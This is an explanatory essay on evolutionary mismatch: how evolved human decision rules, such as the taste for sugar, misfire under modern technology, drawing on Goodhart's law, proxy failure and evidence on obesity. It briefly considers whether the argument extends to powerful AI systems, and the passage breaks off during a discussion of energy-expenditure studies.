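# Why Evolved Human Decision Rules May Fail When Technology Gives People Great Power

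## What is the argument, and what does it assume?

Biologists and psychologists call it evolutionary mismatch when a disposition that helped an animal's ancestors does harm in conditions unlike theirs. Many human dispositions, including appetites and loyalties, are old enough for this to happen, because natural selection shaped them while people lived in small bands and could do little to change the world around them. Some writers also think that these dispositions do more damage as technology multiplies what people can do, and that a machine far more powerful than any person would be dangerous if it acted on the same ones.

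The taste for sugar is the standard example of evolutionary mismatch. Sweet food was scarce for foragers, and sweetness usually meant ripe fruit or honey, both good sources of calories. Because fruit spoils and other people were hungry too, a forager who ate it at once did better than one who waited. Shoppers have the same taste, but in a supermarket sugar is cheap and plentiful, and manufacturers add it to foods that contain no fruit. A shopper who eats as the forager did may develop diabetes after some years. In *Evolutionary Mismatch, Stress, and Competition*, a review of mismatch research, Yong, Lim and colleagues (2026) express this taste as a rule: if there is sweet food, then eat it immediately. The rule doesn't account for how much sweet food will be available tomorrow, which it didn't need to do when sweet food was scarce.

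### The terms

An evolved rule, which psychologists also call a "heuristic" or "drive", is a disposition to respond to a cue in a set way that spread by natural selection because the response, on average, increased inclusive fitness. Inclusive fitness is an organism's success in passing on its genes, counting its effects on relatives in proportion to relatedness. If a woman's help does her daughter and her niece the same amount of good, the help to her niece counts half as much, because she shares about a quarter of her genes by descent with her niece and half with her daughter. Health and happiness count only to the extent that they affect reproduction.

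A rule that helps on average can misfire often and still spread, provided the misfires do little harm. People tend to react to old age or obesity in others as though it were a sign of infection. Yong and colleagues' explanation is that a missed infection could kill, while a false alarm did little harm. The rule produced such errors from the start, so a modern example of one is not evidence that it has stopped working.

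The ancestral environment of a rule is the range of past conditions under which selection favoured it. In *The Past Explains the Present*, a founding paper of evolutionary psychology, Tooby and Cosmides (1990) define it as a statistical composite of the past conditions relevant to a trait, weighted by how often ancestors met them and how much they affected fitness. It is not a particular place, such as the African savannah that people often picture. Each trait therefore has its own ancestral environment. The human eye and the human capacity for language, for example, evolved over different periods and in response to different problems. For most purposes, Tooby and Cosmides accept the Pleistocene, the epoch of ice ages that ended about 12,000 years ago, as shorthand for the human ancestral environment.

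Mismatch, then, is the state in which an evolved rule meets conditions unlike those that selected it and produces worse results than it did there. Both halves of the definition are needed. Yong and colleagues warn against counting every modern misery as mismatch, since grief after a loss and anxiety under threat occur in ancestral conditions as well and belong to the normal working of the rules behind them. They sort real cases by what has changed:

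- The cue may be stronger or weaker than it used to be. Male jewel beetles try to mate with beer bottles, whose colour and gloss exaggerate those of a female.
- Something else may have taken the cue's place. Moths that once steered by the moon now circle street lamps.
- The cue and the response may both be normal while the result is bad, as when migrating thrushes fly their usual course into a glass wall.

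Refined sugar is mainly a case of the first kind.

Power is the size and range of the effects that an agent can have on itself, on others and on the future. Mismatch can occur without any gain in power. Tooby and Cosmides discuss children in Israeli kibbutzim, whom the community raised in small mixed groups from the earliest ages. As adults they showed little sexual interest in one another, although they were not related. The probable cause is a rule that dampens desire between people who spent their first years in close company. For most of human history such people were siblings, so the rule prevented inbreeding. In the kibbutz, a change in childcare made the rule exclude suitable partners, though nobody had become more powerful. Much of the evidence for mismatch is similar. It shows how new surroundings can make an old rule fail, but the effect of power needs separate evidence.

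### Why the rules do not correct themselves

People go on liking sugar and cheeseburgers even when their diet has too many calories and too few vitamins and minerals. If human beings pursued inclusive fitness as a goal, these tastes would fade once they began to cause harm. *Adaptation executors*, an entry on the discussion site LessWrong, describes how creatures with that goal would start to find lettuce delicious and cheeseburgers distasteful on such a diet.

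Most of this literature relies on an explanation from Tooby and Cosmides, whose best-known popular version is *Adaptation-Executers, Not Fitness-Maximizers* (2007) by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on artificial intelligence. Ancestors who liked sugar ate more of it and left more children, and over thousands of generations the genes behind the liking became universal. Each living person has the resulting mechanism, a molecular sensor on the tongue connected to the brain's reward circuits, but the mechanism contains no record of why it evolved. Yudkowsky compares it to a screwdriver, which a designer made to turn cross-headed screws and which will not reshape itself to fit a slotted one. The screwdriver's purpose existed only in the designer's mind, and taste evolved without any designer, through differences in how many children people had.

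So the sensor works as it always did, but the consequences now depend on what shops sell. In Yudkowsky's example, a person wants chocolate, eats it, gets fat and has fewer children as a result, whereas the sensor evolved because following it led people to have more children. He also writes that ice cream contains more sugar, fat and salt than anything our ancestors could find. This is a slight overstatement, since honey has far more sugar by weight, but the combination of all three is new.

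Selection would also build creatures of this kind because fitness plays out over generations, so nobody can use it to decide what to do in a single afternoon. A researcher quoted by Stanford News (2020) makes this point about fullness, sexual pleasure and love of one's children, which can each motivate a person now and promote fitness in the long run without being what anyone maximises.

Biologists often describe animals as if they were trying to leave as many descendants as possible, and this description predicts well in familiar conditions. Tooby and Cosmides accept it as a rough guide but object to taking it literally, because it then gives wrong predictions where conditions have changed. On their account, behaviour is adaptive today only if selection built a suitable rule in the past and the present still resembles the past in the ways that rule depends on. The second condition can suddenly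 stop holding. They call such a change an environmental "mutation" and think a single one can make behaviour maladaptive in many domains.

### The steps

With these terms the argument runs as follows.

1. Natural selection spread rules of conduct that worked on average in the conditions under which human ancestors lived.
2. Technology changes those conditions, and it also increases the power of the people who follow the rules.
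3. The rules change much more slowly than the technology does.
4. So people who follow the rules now get worse results from them than their ancestors did.
5. So an agent that had the same rules and still more power would do worse again.

Step 3 rests largely on dates. Yong and colleagues say that farming began about 12,000 years ago, industry about 250 years ago and information technology about 50 years ago, and that adaptive traits typically take thousands of generations to evolve. If a generation is 25 years, farming began about 480 generations ago and industry about ten.

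Steps 1 to 3 make step 4 likely but don't prove it. New conditions can leave a rule's results unchanged or improve them, even when they give people more power. For example, a parent's devotion to a sick child achieves more with antibiotics than it did without them. Step 4 is likely because selection had already pushed each rule towards whatever worked best in the old conditions, among the variants that happened to arise, so most changes to those conditions will make the rule fit less well. This is a reason to expect some rules to cause trouble, but anyone who uses the argument has to find out case by case which rules do, and how much.

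Step 5 needs separate support. Steps 1 to 4 concern human beings as they are, and researchers can check them against diets, diseases and wars. Step 5 extrapolates from them to an agent that does not yet exist. It assumes that the harm keeps growing with power. It also assumes that the agent keeps its old rules, when a more powerful agent might use its power to remove the mismatch. For example, Yudkowsky would like someone to redesign either chocolate or his biochemistry. Either change would take more technology than people now have, but would make his taste for chocolate harmless.

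If the agent is a machine, someone must also show that it would have these rules. The usual reason to expect this is the proposal to give machines "human values". Some people use that phrase to mean impulses such as the taste for sugar, some to mean the preferences that people state, and others to mean what people would endorse after reflection. A craving that a person regrets is a human value only in the first sense. Step 5 is most plausible for a machine that adopted human impulses wholesale, and few people propose to build one.

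### From an aphorism to a research programme

The best-known statement of the idea is a remark the Harvard biologist Edward O. Wilson made on 9 September 2009, when he appeared at the university's Sanders Theatre with James Watson, co-discoverer of the structure of DNA (Harvard Gazette, *Wilson, Watson reflect on past trials, future directions*, 2009). The moderator asked whether humanity would solve the crises of the next hundred years. Wilson said yes, if people were honest and smart, and then named the obstacle: "paleolithic emotions; medieval institutions; and god-like technology" (Harvard Magazine, *James Watson and Edward O. Wilson*). The Harvard Crimson's *Scientists Recount Their Shared Pasts* gives a slightly different wording and connects the remark with climate change and the loss of species.

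Wilson states steps 2 and 3 briefly but offers no mechanism. Unlike the sugar example, his remark includes institutions, which stand between what people feel and what their technology does. He describes these as out of date too. If he is right, some of the harm that people blame on old emotions may come from old institutions, which are much easier to change.

Later work has tried to explain why technology would keep producing mismatch even though people invent it to meet their needs. Yong and Kanazawa (2025), in *Why Evolutionary Mismatches Are Ubiquitous While Evolutionary Matches Are Rare*, argue that the relief seldom lasts. When people rely on a technology for long enough, it provides too much of what it was meant to provide, or stimulates an evolved disposition far more or far less than natural conditions would. People then invent something else to fix the new problem, and Yong and Kanazawa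 expect this cycle to continue indefinitely. Their claim is stronger than step 4 needs, and if it held without exception, it would also rebut Yudkowsky's hope for a better chocolate.

The 2026 review by Yong, Lim, Tan and Chan extends the list of suspected mismatches from obesity and allergies to loneliness, status anxiety and very low birth rates. Its new proposal is that crowded, unequal and constantly connected societies make people feel they are competing harder than they evolved to, which leads to hostility and social withdrawal. The review gathers other researchers' findings under one explanation but does not test that explanation against rivals, so it is better evidence of how widely researchers now apply the idea than of whether it correctly explains any one problem on the list.

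### Where the objections fall

Critics of the argument are often attacking different steps.

The oldest dispute is about step 1. According to *Adaptationism*, a handbook chapter in the philosophy of biology, Stephen Jay Gould and Richard Lewontin complained that evolutionary thinkers credited far too much to selection and treated organisms as patchworks of separate solutions. If they are right, some human dispositions may be by-products or accidents that never "worked" at all. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Psychology* lists a related objection, that claims about the distant past are untestable stories. Tooby and Cosmides reply that present organisms contain a great deal of information about the conditions that formed them, though they grant that this information is harder to read for some traits than for others.

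Step 3 faces two objections. One is that genes sometimes do keep up. Tooby and Cosmides mention herding peoples who evolved the ability to digest milk after weaning, but treat this as a minor exception. The other is that people learn and their cultures change in years rather than millennia, so "hard-wired" rules may describe people's dispositions but not how they behave.

One objection to step 4 is that technology has solved many problems. Yong and colleagues accept this for vehicles, supermarkets and the internet, but say the harm comes later, after long use. It is also unclear what "worse" means. The kibbutz children had fewer possible spouses, which is a disadvantage for evolutionary fitness, but it is not obvious that anyone was worse off.

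Even people who accept the other steps disagree about step 5. The post *Grounding Value Learning in Evolutionary Psychology* recommends evolved human values as the target for engineers. A commenter replies that human value is "a problem not a solution" and that copying it into a machine would not make the machine safe. In *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, Dale and Saad partly agree with the commenter. They think that fitting AI systems to human preferences could as easily cause a catastrophe as prevent one. But their reason is humanity's moral record, which includes a great deal of cruelty by people with little technology, so a person could share their worry and still reject all of the first four steps.

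## Why does a rule that worked fail when its follower gains power?

More power lets people make new things, get more of the old things and do more with a single act. Each of these can turn a useful evolved rule into a harmful one:

- A proxy comes apart from what it tracked. A proxy is a perceptible stand-in for something that matters, as sweetness stands in for nourishment. Chemists can now make things that taste sweet and provide almost no nourishment.
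- An outside limit disappears. Foragers could follow the rule "eat all there is" because there was seldom much. Scarcity did the work of a stopping rule, which is a second disposition that halts the first, as fullness halts eating.
- The same act has larger effects. A man who lashes out at an insult does more damage with a rifle than with his fists.

In a supermarket, sweetness stops being a reliable proxy for nourishment and the limit on the supply of sweet food disappears at the same time, so the two changes are easy to confuse. But someone with an endless supply of wild figs would have lost only the limit, since figs are still nourishing, and someone who drinks diet cola has only the failed proxy. The rifle doesn't change what the man takes as an insult or how often he hears one.

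### Exaggerated and misleading cues

Herring gull chicks get food by pecking at a parent's bill, which is yellow with a red spot near the tip. Around 1950 the Dutch biologist Niko Tinbergen offered chicks models of heads and bills and counted the pecks. A thin red rod with white bands near its end drew more pecks than a lifelike model of a gull's head. Biologists call this a supernormal stimulus, an exaggerated cue that draws a stronger response than the natural cue the response evolved for.

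A likely explanation is that no wild chick ever saw a bill much redder or more sharply marked than a real one. A chick that pecked more at stronger contrast got as much food as one that knew exactly what its parent looked like would have, so selection never favoured an upper limit on the preference. The same may be true of human tastes. Foragers had no food that was both sweeter than honey and harmful in the amounts available, so always preferring sweeter food served them as well as preferring food as sweet as ripe fruit.

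Supernormal stimuli are older than technology. Yong and Kanazawa give the example of cuckoos, whose eggs resemble the host bird's but are usually larger, so the host takes them for healthier ones. The cuckoo chick then begs so loudly and persistently that the host feeds it ahead of its own young. The host's rules fail because another species gains from exploiting them, much as a company that sells sweets gains from human appetites.

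A cue can also mislead without being exaggerated. Schlaepfer, Runge and Sherman (2002), in *Ecological and evolutionary traps*, describe how a formerly reliable cue stops predicting a good outcome when people suddenly alter an animal's surroundings. Mayflies, for example, lay their eggs in water, which they find by the horizontally polarised light it reflects. Dry asphalt reflects similar light. In the 1990s György Kriska and his colleagues in Hungary saw mayflies laying eggs on roads, where the eggs die, and tested whether polarised light was the reason by setting out sheets of different materials. The insects swarmed over shiny black plastic, which polarises light strongly, and largely ignored pale or matt surfaces.

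Robertson and Blumstein (2019) write that in the most severe traps, animals can prefer the behaviour that gives them the lowest fitness, because the cues that used to mark the best option now mark the worst. Schlaepfer and colleagues warn that a trap can drive a population extinct if the population falls below a critical size before it adapts. Many species nonetheless persist in landscapes people have transformed. A mathematical model in *How the type of anthropogenic change alters the consequences of ecological traps* (2012) suggests that rapid evolution may save many of them. In the model, extinction is more likely when people degrade a habitat the animals already use than when people add a new, deceptive one.

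These animal cases show that a cue can occur without the benefit it once signaled. Unlike the mayflies, people make most of the things that mislead them, so the cases can't explain why inventors, who could make other things, so often make ones that trigger an old response without the old benefit.

### When a limit disappears

A hypothetical model shows how a population can lack a stopping rule that would later be valuable. Suppose that eating x kilocalories in a day brings a net benefit of x − x²/5000, in arbitrary units. The first term is the good that food does, and the second is the harm of eating too much, which is slight at first and grows with the square of the amount. The net benefit peaks at 1,250 when a person eats 2,500 kcal, and each additional kilocalorie does more harm than good.

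Eating all the available food gives a person the best possible payoff while the supply stays below 2,500 kcal. When 4,000 kcal are available, the same rule gives a payoff of 800, while stopping at 2,500 kcal would give 1,250.

Now suppose that some people are born with a rule that stops them at 2,500 kcal, and that the machinery for it uses up 10 units every day, whether or not the rule operates. On days when the surplus is 4,000 kcal, the rule saves 450 units, so it gives a net benefit only if such days make up more than 10/450 of the total, which is about 2.2%, or eight days a year. Where such days are rarer, people without the rule do slightly better and selection removes it.

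| Food available (kcal) | Benefit of eating it all | Benefit with a stopping rule, before its cost | Share of days above which the stopping rule pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 1,200 | 1,200 | never |
| 3,000 | 1,200 | 1,250 | 20% |
| 4,000 | 800 | 1,250 | 2.2% |
| 5,000 | 0 | 1,250 | 0.8% |

In this model, selection makes the ancestors 10 units a day better off by leaving out the rule. If their descendants have 4,000 kcal to eat every day, they lose 450 units a day without it, more than a third of the most they could get. The loss also grows faster than the excess. An excess of 1,500 kcal does nine times as much harm as an excess of 500 kcal.

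The most important thing the model leaves out is body fat. It treats each day separately, but a forager who eats 4,000 kcal today can live off the surplus tomorrow. If the body stored the extra 1,500 kcal without loss and the next day brought no food, the forager would get 2,300 units over the two days. A forager who stopped at 2,500 kcal and let the rest rot would get 1,250 units. Overeating is therefore a good policy where shortage often follows plenty, and a stopping rule would lose the forager far more than 10 units.

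People also feel full, so the practical question is how much food that takes and of what kind, which diet trials can measure. The model allows only two kinds of person, whereas a real disposition would vary in strength. It also leaves out the effort of finding food, which tends to stop a forager well before the food runs out. And a stopping rule has to arise by mutation before selection can spread it. All the numbers are made up, so the 2.2% doesn't estimate anything in human history. The conclusion that applies to real cases is that selection can't be expected to protect people against a danger their ancestors rarely met.

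"Rest when nothing needs doing" was also a safe rule for people who had to walk to find food and water, because something nearly always needed doing. Cars and desk jobs removed the need to move but didn't change how much people like to rest.

### When the same act does more

Larger effects alone do not make a good rule bad. Suppose that when a man hits back at an insult, he gains respect worth 1 unit nine times out of ten and loses 5 units the other time. The rule gains him 0.4 units on average. If a new weapon made both the gain and the loss ten times as large, the rule would gain him 4 units on average, and he would have more reason to follow it than before.

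The rule turns bad if the harm grows faster than the benefit. A gun may win the man no more respect than his fists did, and if the harm alone rises tenfold, to 50 units, he loses 4.1 units on average. Rules that selection tuned when errors did little harm could plausibly fail this way. For example, a tendency to raise false alarms does far more harm when the person who raises them can order an air strike. Losses from which nobody recovers are worse still, because no later gain can make up for them.

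Larger effects also reach more people. Effects on strangers count towards the follower's inclusive fitness only if they in turn affect the follower or the follower's relatives. This mattered little when people could do little to distant strangers. A fishing crew with modern nets can empty waters that other communities depend on, and the rule "catch what you can" may still serve the crew well for years. Yong and Kanazawa would not call this mismatch unless it affected human reproduction or survival. They count exhaust fumes because the fumes pollute the air people breathe, but they do not count damage to nature as such. On that definition, some of the largest harms of powerful technology fall outside the theory of mismatch, even when evolved rules help to cause them.

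### Goodhart's law

The economist Charles Goodhart described a version of the proxy problem in 1975. Writing about British monetary policy, he observed that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it". For instance, a government may notice that some financial quantity moves with inflation, then find that the connection weakens once it tries to use that quantity to control inflation. People now usually summarize Goodhart's law by saying that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target.

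In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) distinguish several mechanisms that are all called Goodhart's law. In their basic set-up, a decision-maker cares about a goal, G, but can observe only a proxy, M. The decision-maker therefore accepts every state of the world in which M exceeds some threshold, and can select more strictly by raising it.

The mildest mechanism, called regressional, requires only error in the proxy. If the proxy M equals the goal G plus random noise, the cases with the highest M tend to have both a high G and lucky noise, so their G is usually lower than M suggests. *Embedded Agency* (2019), an overview of problems in the theory of artificial agents, gives the example of choosing basketball players by height alone. Selecting for a higher M can still raise G. If G and the noise are independent and normally distributed with equal variance,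 each additional point of M brings half a point of G on average.

However, the shape of the noise matters a great deal. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) analyses the same equation and finds only a weak form of the law when the noise is normally distributed. When very large errors are common enough that the noise has a thicker tail than the goal, the highest values of M can come mostly from error, and among them a higher M can go with a lower G.

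Extremal Goodhart is the form closest to evolved rules. Here the proxy tracked the goal well over the range in which anyone observed it, and selection pushes the world outside that range. Manheim and Garrabrant describe two ways in which this happens:

- The proxy may be a simplification that was good enough in the old range. The eating model fits this description. "More food is better" amounts to dropping the term x²/5000. For a meal of 500 kcal that term takes away only a tenth of the benefit, and at 4,000 kcal it takes away four fifths.
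- The relationship itself may change at some boundary. Their example is an instrument that measures wind speed correctly up to the limit of its design and reads too low above it. A sweet taste was a fair guide to calories among natural foods, and that relationship ends where artificial sweeteners begin.

The remaining mechanisms involve interference with the proxy. In a causal failure, for example, a teacher changes the grades, which raises M without affecting learning. In an adversarial failure, other people with different goals respond to the measure. According to one story, possibly a legend, Indians bred cobras after the British authorities offered a reward for dead ones.

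Manheim and Garrabrant write that the importance of these effects "depends on the amount of power directed towards optimizing the proxy". By power they mean how hard and how widely an agent can search for states that score high on the proxy, rather than the size of its effects in general. A forager could search a few valleys for the sweetest thing to eat, while a food company can search thousands of recipes and is much more likely to find one outside the range in which sweetness was a good guide. According to *Embedded Agency*, extremal failures are harder to anticipate than regressional ones, because behaviour changes sharply as the system scales up. This means that a proxy can work well through many increases in power and fail at the next.

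The mathematics of Goodhart's law doesn't depend on intention, so it can apply to natural selection, which has no goals and chooses no measures, even though the law was written for people who choose a measure to pursue a goal. It requires a quantity that was once correlated with fitness and a process that increases that quantity, such as the choices of shoppers and manufacturers.

### Proxy failure in brains, firms and ecosystems

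In 1902 the French authorities in Hanoi offered a reward for dead rats, and later for rats' tails. Residents handed in thousands of tails, but people began to see live rats without tails, presumably left to breed. Some residents were also farming rats for the reward. In *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails* (*Behavioral and Brain Sciences*, 2024), John, Caldwell and colleagues use the episode to introduce a general theory of what they call proxy failure.

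The theory has four parts: a regulator (in Hanoi, the government), a goal (fewer rats), a proxy (rat tails) and the agents whom the regulator rewards or selects by that proxy (the residents). John and colleagues argue that a pressure towards failure arises whenever the proxy has consequences for the agents and there are many ways to produce it without also producing the goal. The agents will then tend to find the easiest way, which often does nothing for the goal. The agents don't have to intend this or even be conscious, because blind variation and selection will also find it, given time.

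They think a regulator can seldom do without proxies, because it usually can't observe its goal directly, can't foresee every consequence of what it rewards, and has to rank its options somehow to choose among them.

Their example from the brain is addiction. They treat dopamine, a chemical messenger, as one of the brain's proxies for the value of an action. The agents are patterns of neural activity, which compete for attention and time, and dopamine strengthens the patterns that precede it. Many addictive drugs raise dopamine directly, so they strengthen the patterns that lead to drug-taking, regardless of the drug's effect on the person's health. In firms, the proxies are often performance targets. Lincoln Electric once paid typists by the keystroke, and typists reportedly spent their lunch hours tapping a single key.

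Some cases come from ecosystems, where nobody sets a target. Females of many bird and fish species prefer redder males, and one explanation is that red pigments require a lot of resources or are closely tied to good health. Some male fish have evolved to make other pigments, which may require fewer resources, and some male birds have feather structures that look more colourful without containing more pigment. Newborn opossums have to crawl to a teat to survive, and one observer counted 18 young competing for 13 teats. Speed in this race is the mother's proxy for quality, and the young of such species have unusually strong forelimbs. John and colleagues interpret this as overinvestment in the test, since a less healthy infant with strong limbs can beat a healthier one.

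The pressure doesn't always lead to failure. It is weakest where something selects among the regulators. A firm whose targets reward useless work may go bankrupt, and a female who chooses poor mates leaves fewer descendants. Natural selection on people also checks human tastes, but slowly. People can also notice the problem and resist, and laws can help.

The theory suggests why inventors keep producing things that mislead people. Selection fitted each rule to past conditions, so even random change would tend to separate the proxy from the goal. But invention is directed, and John and colleagues argue that optimising a proxy steers exploration towards the conditions in which the proxy fails. If shoppers buy what tastes best, companies that search for better taste prosper, whether or not their food is more nourishing.

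This explanation is persuasive, but it is a framework with few tests behind it. John and colleagues say that nobody has yet rigorously tested their claim that complexity makes failure more likely, and that they don't know what a formal model of the whole mechanism would look like. It's also unclear whether the same process is at work in Hanoi and in the brain, or whether describing both in the same terms makes different processes look alike.

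One commentator, Pernu (2024), goes further and questions the word "failure". In *Proxy failure as a feature of adaptive control systems*, he argues that whether a proxy fails or succeeds depends on how wide a view of the system the observer takes. Aspartame, an artificial sweetener that John and colleagues also discuss, illustrates this. It binds to the tongue's receptors for sweetness and is about 200 times as potent as sugar. If the purpose of those receptors is to find calories, they fail, but a dieter who wants the taste without the calories succeeds, as does the company that sells the drink. John and colleagues accept much of this. They say that a claim of failure always refers to the goal of a particular regulator, and they call the dieter's trick "proxy appropriation". The mechanism they describe survives Pernu's objection, because sweetness is no longer a reliable sign of calories,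 but anyone who calls the result bad has to say whom it is bad for.

Another commentator, Ainslie (2024), raises a more specific objection about addiction in *Behavioral proxies compete by the time courses of their rewards*. He thinks that behaviour has to follow reward because natural selection is slow, and that addictions reward people in the same way as sensible choices do, differing only in timing. On this view, the addict may have no separate goal that dopamine has failed to serve, only some rewards that come early and others that come late. That would also describe the sugar case, where the pleasure is immediate and the diabetes takes years.

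### Why technology so often produces mismatch

Yong and Kanazawa think that long reliance on a technology nearly always ends in mismatch, in one or more of three ways. In what they call oversupply, a society builds a technology to meet the needs of its least capable members, so the average member gets too much. For example, a food system that can feed people who can't hunt or farm produces more than most people need. In hyperstimulation, products such as junk food and pornography become supernormal stimuli. In hypostimulation, a technology does a job that the body or mind used to do, and the unused capacity weakens.

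Oversupply and hypostimulation arise mostly because an outside limit has disappeared. Scarcity used to limit how much people ate, and necessity used to keep them moving. Hyperstimulation arises when a proxy stops tracking what it once stood for. None of the three involves actions having larger effects, so the theory covers only part of what power does.

The examples also vary in quality. Obesity and inactivity are plausible, but Yong and Kanazawa also suggest that microwave ovens contribute to obesity, because people who eat cold food burn calories warming it to body temperature. Warming a kilogram of food from 5°C to 37°C takes about 32 kcal at most, little more than 1% of a day's intake. This could add up over years, but people were heating food over fires long before they had microwaves.

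The larger difficulty is the definition of a match. Yong and Kanazawa count a technology as a match only if it solves a problem that people could not otherwise solve and creates no new problem. Any new problem that affects fitness makes it a mismatch, however small the problem or great the benefit. They accept that a sedentary person in a warm house may have higher fitness than a homeless person, but still count the house as a mismatch. They also count modern medicine as a mismatch, partly because it keeps alive people who "should have" died. This standard makes matches rare, and because the theory deliberately sets aside the net effect, it doesn't show whether technology leaves people better or worse off.

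Spectacles are a useful test because they seem to restore a match. Yong and colleagues list short sight among the consequences of mismatch, so the lenses correct a problem that modern life probably made more common. They focus light on the retina, so the eye and brain work much as they do in someone with good sight. None of the three routes seems to apply in any serious way. People with normal vision have no use for spectacles, so a plentiful supply does no harm, and the lenses don't make the world more vivid than it was for a forager with good eyes.

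Yong and Kanazawa could reply that spectacles are trivial tools, like the nail clippers and mugs they exempt, but spectacles aren't trivial to someone who can't otherwise drive or recognise a face across a room. They could also say that spectacles leave the causes of short sight in place and make them easier to ignore. That may be true, but spectacles don't create those causes. Or they could extend their argument about medicine and say that spectacles help people whom natural selection would once have removed. This would save their claim, but only by counting almost any help for a disadvantaged person as a mismatch, and we would then learn little from it about what technology does.

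Iodised salt, like spectacles, meets a need that can be fully met, and no appetite drives people to keep going after that. It prevents goitre, a swelling of the thyroid gland, in places where the soil contains little iodine. People can't taste the iodine, so they don't eat more salt to get it. But people often go on wanting food, entertainment and status after more has stopped doing them any good, and a seller can profit from the excess. Yong and Kanazawa's prediction is much more convincing for technologies that serve these desires than for technology in general.

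## What does the evidence on eating show?

Researchers have studied the desire for food more closely than any of these other desires, and obesity is the clearest sign that people keep eating after it stops doing them good. Doctors usually define obesity by body mass index (BMI), which is weight in kilograms divided by the square of height in metres. A BMI of 25 or more counts as overweight, and 30 or more as obese. The World Health Organization estimates that about 2.5 billion adults were overweight in 2022. About 890 million of them, or 16% of all adults, were obese, and the adult obesity rate had more than doubled since 1990. *Ultraprocessed or minimally processed diets following healthy dietary guidelines* (Dicken, Jassil and colleagues, 2025) puts the number of people worldwide who are overweight or obese at three billion.

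Human genes can't have changed much since 1990, so the rise in obesity since then must come mostly from how people live. The usual evolutionary explanation treats two separate rules as one: "eat whenever food is available", which is about how much to eat, and "choose the most calories for the effort", which is about what to eat. The evidence is much better for the rule about what to eat.

### Choosing the most calories for the effort

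Ecologists use optimal foraging theory to work out which feeding choices would bring an animal the most energy per unit of time. In the standard model, each food has an energy content, E, and a handling time, h, the time the animal needs to catch, prepare and eat the food after finding it. The animal gains energy fastest if it takes a food only when E/h is higher than the average rate at which it could gain energy by ignoring that food and looking for something better.

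The Aché of eastern Paraguay lived by hunting and gathering when anthropologists first studied them, and they gained about 870 kcal per hour of foraging. A forager with that average should pass up a root that supplies 500 kcal for an hour of digging and preparation, but take fruit that supplies 2,000 kcal for an hour's work. If game became scarce and the average fell to 400 kcal, the forager should start digging up roots. So a forager who follows this rule will often walk past edible food, unlike someone who eats whatever is available.

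Field studies of the Aché and of peoples in Ecuador and Venezuela found that their choices largely fitted the model. Experiments with old-field mice gave a similar result. The mice ate about a gram of food a day whether they got millet, sunflower seeds or peanuts. When they had a choice, they ate almost nothing but peanuts, which gave them the most energy per unit of handling time. People also tend to prefer foods with more calories per gram. Researchers have found this in four-year-olds choosing among fruits and vegetables, and in adults choosing among foods from cucumber to chocolate.

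A hamburger meal with fries and a sugary drink contains over 1,100 kcal. An Aché forager would have needed about an hour and a quarter to get that many calories, while a customer can get them in a few minutes.

Some writers explain the taste for fat the same way they explain the taste for sugar. Fat has more than twice as many calories per gram as protein or carbohydrate, and people need some of it to stay healthy, but farms and factories have made it plentiful. Trans fats fit this account well. Natural foods contain very little of them, but manufacturers make them by adding hydrogen to vegetable oils. They increase the risk of heart disease.

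Saturated fat is a harder case. One account holds that people now eat too much of it because livestock are fatter than wild game. Advocates of "paleo" diets reply that saturated fat was always harmless and that the real novelty is the amount of carbohydrate people eat. Both sides blame mismatch, so that idea can't settle which food to avoid. In *Energy expenditure and obesity across the economic spectrum*, McGrosky, Luke and colleagues (2025) note that foragers and small-scale farmers often eat more carbohydrate and less fat than the average American, which counts against the paleo account.

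### Why people might eat more than they need

Body fat, which the earlier model of eating left out, is central to explanations of why people overeat. In 1962 the American geneticist James Neel proposed that diabetes was common because selection had once favoured the genes behind it. He suggested that people with "thrifty" genes stored food efficiently as fat in times of plenty and so were more likely to survive a famine, but that the same genes make people ill where famines no longer happen. Other researchers extended the idea to obesity, to explain why people would eat whenever food was available.

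The British biologist John Speakman objected that this explanation predicts more obesity than we see. If thrifty genes had given people even a small advantage for two million years, nearly everyone would have them, and nearly everyone with enough food would be obese. He also pointed out that foragers don't fatten up between famines.

Speakman's alternative, the "drifty gene" hypothesis, holds that predators once limited how fat human ancestors could safely become, because fat animals are easier to catch. When those ancestors began to protect themselves with fire, weapons and larger groups, extra fat became less dangerous. Mutations in the genes that had kept weight down then did little harm, so they spread or vanished by chance. People therefore inherited widely varying upper limits on weight, and the differences show when food is plentiful. If this is correct, technology began to weaken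 a human stopping rule long before supermarkets existed.

Daniel Nettle, Clare Andrews and Melissa Bateson proposed a third explanation in 2017, the insurance hypothesis. Fat protects animals against going hungry, so they should store more of it when there are signs that food may run short. On this view, the rule is closer to "eat more than you need if you can't count on your next meal", and insecurity about food makes people fat, rather than abundance itself.

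Some genetic evidence favours Speakman over Neel. In 2016 Guanlin Wang and Speakman examined 115 genetic variants associated with BMI and found signs of positive selection at only nine. At five of the nine, selection had favoured the variant for leanness. But such tests can miss weak selection spread over many genes. There is also at least one good candidate for a thrifty gene. Ryan Minster and colleagues reported in the same year that a variant common in Samoans but very rare in most other populations adds about 1.4 BMI points per copy and shows signs of positive selection.

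People also differ in how they respond to the same surplus, as Speakman would expect. In a study published in 1990, Claude Bouchard and colleagues overfed twelve pairs of identical male twins by 1,000 kcal a day, six days a week, for 100 days. The men gained between about 4 and 13 kg, and the gains were much more similar within pairs than between them. This is evidence of inherited differences in storing fat, but it doesn't show whether those differences arose by drift.

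The best evidence for the insurance hypothesis comes from animals, which put on fat when experimenters restrict their access to food. Nettle and his colleagues combined 125 studies of people and found that those who worried about getting enough food were more likely to be heavy, but only among adult women in high-income countries. They concluded that the hypothesis can't by itself explain the distribution of obesity. It might still partly explain why poorer women in rich countries are heavier, though the foods they can afford may be another reason.

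Only the simplest version of Neel's idea implies that people in general have no effective stopping rule. Under Speakman's hypothesis, people have one, but it stops some of them much later than others. Under the insurance hypothesis, the rule adjusts to how secure the food supply seems.

### Eating more or moving less

People might also gain weight because they move less, as one would expect if they are inclined to rest whenever nothing needs doing. McGrosky and colleagues tested this with data on 4,213 adults from 34 populations, including foragers, herders, small-scale farmers and people in industrial countries. The data included each person's energy use over one or two weeks, measured by a method called doubly labelled water, in which the person drinks water containing rare forms of hydrogen and oxygen. Both leave the body in water, but the oxygen also leaves in carbon dioxide. Researchers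 use the difference in how fast the two disappear to calculate how much carbon dioxide the person produced, and from that how much energy they used.

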